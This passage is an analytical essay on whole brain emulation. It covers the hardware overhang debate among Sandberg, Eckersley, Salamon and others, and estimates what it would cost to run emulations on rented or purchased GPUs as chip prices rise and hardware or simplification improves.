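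Neuroscience plays the role for emulation that software plays for AI, and Sandberg says the overhang applies there too. If researchers get stuck on neuroscience, emulation could arrive as abruptly as the late-arriving AI that worries him.

The conclusion also depends on hardware becoming good enough at a roughly fixed date, so that a later arrival means a longer wait and more spare hardware. For emulation that date isn't fixed, because nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs. Sandberg's 2014 model varies the level of detail, and the cases limited by neuroscience or scanning tend to arrive earlier than those limited by computing. The early cases are therefore often the ones with spare hardware, which is the opposite of what the title of his essay suggests.

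The transition to emulation could be late but smooth, because computing power could stay scarce until the late 2060s if emulating a brain requires level 6 detail. Sandberg, by contrast, writes that it seems hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. The calendar date matters less than how long computing power has been sufficient. Sandberg's argument still works for any given level of detail, since each year of waiting for neuroscience adds to the surplus of computing power.

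### Which order is safer?

In his essay, Sandberg fears an abrupt change because most societies would be unprepared and whoever was first would gain a large advantage, which would tempt competitors to neglect safety. He suggests building institutions to handle a late breakthrough, but doubts that many people would maintain them for something that seemed unlikely. Slowing the progress of computers would also help, though he asks who would want to do that. He sees more promise in speeding up scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation arrives while computing power is still scarce.

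In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations.

The preferences for scarce hardware and for a larger population can be reconciled if the larger population matters because it includes more kinds of people. A collection of scans would let the first projects run many different people instead of many copies of one, which would make it harder for a single superorganism to dominate. The ideal order would then be scanning, neuroscience, computing. But it is hard to see who would pay for the scans before a mouse emulation works, and by then much of the neuroscience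 will be finished.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of processors can control who uses them, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. The order of arrival affects how serious such theft would be. If one emulation needs a whole data centre, a thief who takes over a data centre can run only one, but with a large surplus of computing power the same theft could provide room for thousands. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing the methods and software, but warn that this may be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

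In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon sees a possible benefit in spare hardware. Salamon is interested in whether emulated researchers could more carefully develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before the next country did. If the first developer of emulation had a similar lead and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than real time, the researchers would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety.

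Present hardware would provide far less than that. Emulations running at about five times real time would experience a four-year lead as 20 years. The leader could run more copies instead, but Sandberg's point about ten thousand researchers suggests that extra copies wouldn't replace the missing time. The benefit also depends on a long lead and a cautious leader. With rivals only months behind, even cautious researchers would feel pressure to hurry. Salamon considers neuroscience the most likely bottleneck, and is most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI, since better neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI.

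According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later part of Bostrom's book, a slower transition may be easier to control but is more likely to produce several competing powers. This supports Salamon's side of the argument only if one dominant project would use its position well. Shulman's example of a police force made of identical copies is a reason to doubt that it would.

The case for rushing the neuroscience is also much weaker if the scarce hardware is memory rather than arithmetic. At level 4, a billion dollars may already buy enough arithmetic, so computing may no longer be able to arrive last. Another ten years of waiting would multiply the hardware surplus by about 54 if it grows with AI chip performance, but by only 2.4 if it grows with memory per dollar.

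## How fast could their number grow after the first success?

Even if the world has enough chips for thousands of emulations when the first one works, those chips will already be doing other work. An extra copy will run only if someone outbids the chips' current users, so the number of emulations will grow as the cost of running one falls or as people find uses worth paying for.

### What an hour of thought costs

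In the memo's central case, an emulation runs on 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. An hour of thought therefore costs $40,000 if the emulation runs at real time and $8,000 if it runs at five times real time. Emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior knowledge worker, who costs $200 an hour in the memo's comparison.

Even this comparison favors the emulation. The memo assumes that it works every hour, but a faithful copy of a person would probably need to sleep. Eight hours of sleep for every sixteen awake would raise the cost of a waking hour by half, unless the employer kept restarting a rested copy, as Shulman suggests. The central case also deletes over half of the synapses. An emulation that kept them all would need 44,000 chips and cost 440 times the wage to run at real time.

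### Renting the chips

An H100 rented for about $2 an hour at the start of 2026, but rents have risen since. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, gives one-year contract prices of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, reported in the Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), rise from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for customers without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

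| Price used | Dollars per H100-hour | One emulation, per hour | Multiple of a $200 wage, at five times to one times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $34,000 | 34 to 170 |
| The memo's price | 2.00 | $40,000 | 40 to 200 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $47,000 | 47 to 235 |
| Silicon Data, August 2026 | about 3 | $60,000 | 60 to 300 |
| Nebius, no long contract, October 2026 | 4.50 | $90,000 | 90 to 450 |

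The rows cover different kinds of deal, so they exaggerate how fast any one price rose. News reports citing the same data company also disagree about how much the H100's price has risen since January, with Asianet Newsable giving 35% and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) giving 54%. But prices clearly rose, which is unusual for hardware this old. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* follows a fixed group of chips dating from 2020 to 2023, including the H100. The group's median rent rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

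Money alone might not have been enough to get 20,000 chips in 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s early that year, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. AI companies take the largest blocks on contracts of four or five years. One 50-megawatt contract covers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, with enough memory for four emulations, but the tenant keeps them until the contract ends. Some tenants do sublet part of their chips, so a high enough offer might free some sooner. (SemiAnalysis arranges some of these rentals itself and may have an interest in making the market sound dramatic, but the other price data also show rising rents.)

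A project could buy its chips instead. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page by the chip rental company Spheron, lists single H100s at $25,000 to $35,000, so 20,000 of them would cost $500 million to $700 million. Spread over five years of constant use, with electricity added, that is $14,000 to $19,000 an hour. Servers, networking and buildings would add to this. Owning is probably cheaper than renting, but running the emulation at real time would still cost at least 70 times the wage.

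### Waiting for cheaper hardware

Better hardware would eventually close the gap with wages. How long that takes depends on which of the earlier rates of progress applies.

| What gets cheaper | Years per tenfold gain | Years to close a 40-fold gap | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer arithmetic (2008 roadmap) | 6.4 | 10 | 15 |
| AI chip performance, 2023–2025 | 5.8 | 9 | 13 |
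| Memory on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 27 | 43 | 62 |

At $3 per chip instead of $2, the first two rows get about a year longer and the last about five years longer.

Memory determines how many chips the memo's emulation needs, so the last row is the most relevant. Nebius's price list suggests somewhat faster progress, though one company's prices during a shortage are weak evidence. Its B300, about three years newer than the H100, has 3.6 times the memory for 2.1 times the rent. Enough B300s to match the memory of 20,000 H100s would cost $53,000 an hour instead of $90,000. If memory per rental dollar kept improving at that pace, it would grow tenfold in about 13 years and close the gap in 21 to 30 years.

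Electricity also has to get cheaper, or chips have to use less of it. Electricity for 20,000 H100s costs $2,800 an hour, which is 14 times the wage, so an emulation running in real time wouldn't be competitive even if the chips were free.

### Simplifying a working emulation

Software could reduce the cost of running an emulation much faster if, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, early emulations need finer detail than mature ones. The roadmap's printed totals imply that going from level 6 to level 5, which drops the chemistry, cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 1,000, and going on to level 4 cuts it by a further factor of 10,000.

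The number of chips falls by less than this, because memory becomes the limit at level 4. The table shows how many H100s one real-time emulation needs, using both the printed totals and the totals recalculated from the roadmap's own inputs.

| Level | H100s, printed totals | H100s, recalculated totals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 billion | 150 billion |
| 5 | 150 million | 15 million |
| 4 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

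Either way, going from level 6 to level 4 cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of a million or more. At their 2023–2025 rate of improvement, chips would take 35 years to provide the same gain. A project that could barely afford one level 5 emulation might be able to run 100 at level 4 on the same chips, or 1,500 according to the printed totals.

A project that began with a slow level 5 emulation would gain speed instead of copies by moving to level 4. The 125,000 H100s that can hold one level 5 emulation would run it 120 times slower than real time. They could also hold only one level 4 emulation, but would run it at close to real time.

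The first working emulation would make simplification easier, because it could serve as the "gold standard" that Sandberg and Bostrom wanted for testing simpler models. Researchers could save its state and run the same minute of experience twice, once in full detail and once with a simpler rule for the synapses in one brain area. They could record every neuron both times, which nobody can do in a living mammal. Because small differences between copies grow, they would also need several runs in full detail to learn how much variation is normal. They could repeat the test for each brain area and keep the computationally demanding detail only where removing it made a difference.

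Tests of a few seconds might take minutes or hours each, so this stage could go quickly. Learning is harder to test, because a mistake may show up only after a simulated year, which takes ten weeks at five times real time. More copies would let researchers test more learning rules at once but wouldn't make any single test shorter. At the memo's price, each simulated year at that speed would cost $70 million, so trying ten rules on three copies each would cost about $2 billion. The researchers would also have to decide how much change is too much, since healthy people also change over a year. The memo adds that wrong learning rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter, with effects nobody could predict.

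Success would also give companies a reason to design special chips, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered too expensive to develop unless they had other uses. In 2005 Weinstein and Lee simulated a motor neuron on a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The simulation ran four times faster than real time and about ten times faster than ordinary software. But simulating a single neuron avoids the hardest part, and they later wrote that large, densely connected networks will need new techniques. For a level 4 emulation, the most useful special chip would probably have a lot of memory and little capacity for arithmetic.

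### How small could an emulation become?

To match a wage of $200 an hour when each chip costs $2 an hour, an emulation would have to fit on 100 H100s at real time, or 500 at five times real time. Buying 100 H100s costs $2.5 million to $3.5 million, not far from the million dollars at which Sandberg expects emulations to begin competing with people. Those 100 to 500 chips have 8 to 40 terabytes of memory, or between 0.4 and 1.9 bits for each synapse in a human brain. The models discussed so far use 16 to 32 bytes per synapse, at least 60 times as much.

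The information in a brain might nevertheless be that compact. Sandberg and Bostrom report that each synapse holds slightly under one bit in models of networks that store associations. A model fitted to Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, gives a quarter of a bit per synapse, while estimates based on the geometry of neurons' branches give 3 to 5 bits. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about two bits per waking second, or 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime, which would fit in less than 200 megabytes.

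These figures don't show how to build such a compact emulation. Landauer's estimate covers only what a memory test can detect, which probably leaves out much of how someone moves, sees and reacts. Even a network that stores little information per synapse can need a large program to run it, because the program has to record which neurons each synapse connects.

Distillation might avoid copying individual synapses, but the memo couldn't put useful bounds on how much smaller the result would be. The hard part would be imitating how a person changes over years. If the training data had to cover ten years of one emulation's life, collecting them would take two years at five times real time and cost about $700 million. Running copies in parallel could provide many examples of short conversations, but it wouldn't shorten those two years, because the years of a life have to be run in order.

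The memo raises two further doubts. A network that faithfully reproduces a person's thinking would also reproduce the brain's inefficiencies, including the parts that do nothing for abstract thought, so it might never run as efficiently as software written for a particular job. Somebody would also have to live through the years of experience recorded in the training data, which the memo describes as a serious moral concern.

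If the first successful emulation ran at level 5 or 6, dropping chemistry could therefore bring large savings within months. One that already ran at level 4 would have much less to drop. Deleting synapses would probably cut costs by a factor of two to five, and closing the rest of the gap with wages would depend on distillation or new hardware.

### What hardware would the first project already own?

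When a company finishes training a large AI system, it already has the hardware to run many copies, because training takes far more computing than running one copy. A developer that had trained a leading language model on 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies as soon as training finished, if each copy needed 8 to 16 H100s.

The nearest thing an emulation project has to a training run is tracing the neurons through the scan, which contains about 10<sup>21</sup> image points. (Sandberg and Bostrom count 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, for slightly different dimensions.) The computing required depends on the method. Flood-filling networks, which researchers used on the cubic millimetre of human cortex, start from a point inside a neuron and spread outwards, repeatedly deciding which neighbouring points belong to the same cell. This takes about 10<sup>5</sup> operations per image point. A newer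 method estimates directly whether neighbouring points belong together, and Sheridan and colleagues reported in 2022 that it was about as accurate with a hundredth of the computing.

Image analysis suits the AI circuits that brain models can't use, so an H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on it.

| Method | Operations in total | H100-years | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on one emulation's 20,000 H100s |
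|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer method | 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | $0.6 million | 14 hours |
| Flood-filling networks | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | $56 million | 2 months |

(The memo gives 300 H100-years as its upper figure, but its own inputs produce ten times that.)

Tracing fast enough to keep up with a one-year scan would take between 32 and 3,200 H100s, at most a sixth of what one emulation needs. Fitting the 1.2 million blocks of tissue back together would take additional computing, though probably less than the tracing, according to the memo. Even if the project had to run the 3,200-chip tracing method ten times within the year, it would have only enough chips to run one or two emulations. So it would finish the scan without a stock of spare chips, and would have to find new ones for nearly every copy.

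Finding the learning rules could be an exception, if researchers simulated the molecules in synapses instead of measuring real ones. The memo estimates that each simulated measurement would take 10,000 to a million H100-hours, assuming somebody first adapts the software to GPUs. Making ten thousand such measurements in a year would occupy between 11,000 and 1.1 million H100s. The upper figure is enough hardware to run 57 emulations, and all of it would become available once the learning rules were finished. Laboratory measurements would not leave a project with this spare hardware, so the choice between simulation and laboratory work could determine whether the first emulation has one copy or dozens within weeks.

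### Who would pay more for the chips?

The memo expects AI with human-level abilities within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, well before human emulation. The owner of 20,000 H100s could then run either one emulation or 1,250 to 2,500 copies of an AI system (about 200 if future systems need 100 chips each). The AI would be a much better choice for most work. In the memo's example, a language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, which is around a million times as expensive. Even if the model wrote a thousand times as many words in drafts and checks, it would still be about a thousand times cheaper.

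Better AI might also make emulations more expensive by driving up the price of chips. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools already return five to ten times what they cost, so customers could pay much more for computing before cutting back. This is a rough figure from an enthusiastic user, but if it is even partly right, emulation projects would be competing for chips with buyers who can afford to pay more than they do now.

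A worldwide halt to AI development would make chips much easier to get, since nobody could use them to train new systems. According to the memo, this is the most promising situation for emulations, but there is only a 10% chance that international politics would allow it, even if emulations turned out to be useful.

The reply to the memo's argument is that some uses need a particular person. A dying person may want to continue as an emulation, and even a very good AI system wouldn't be them. An organisation may want the judgement of one trusted individual. The memo also says that any case for emulations has to rest on a person's identity, values or way of thinking, but that few such uses are likely to justify the expense. Living people can do most trusted work with AI tools, and an organisation would have to be very sure that an emulation was accurate before relying on its judgement.

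Demand of this kind could support the first emulations but probably not thousands of them. At $2 per chip-hour, running one continuously for a year costs $350 million. To cover that, every 2,000 hours of its work, about a year's work for a human employee, would have to be worth between $16 million and $80 million, depending on its speed. A few people are paid that much, and a copy of one of them might cover its running cost for a while, but the tenth copy would probably be worth much less than the first.

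Storing an emulation would cost far less than running it. At the memo's price of $20 per terabyte per month, saving the contents of 20,000 H100s to ordinary cloud storage would cost about $32,000 a month, less than the cost of running the emulation for an hour. Several hundred people's emulations could take turns on one set of chips, each running for about a day a year. The number of people with an emulation could therefore grow much faster than the number of emulations running at once.
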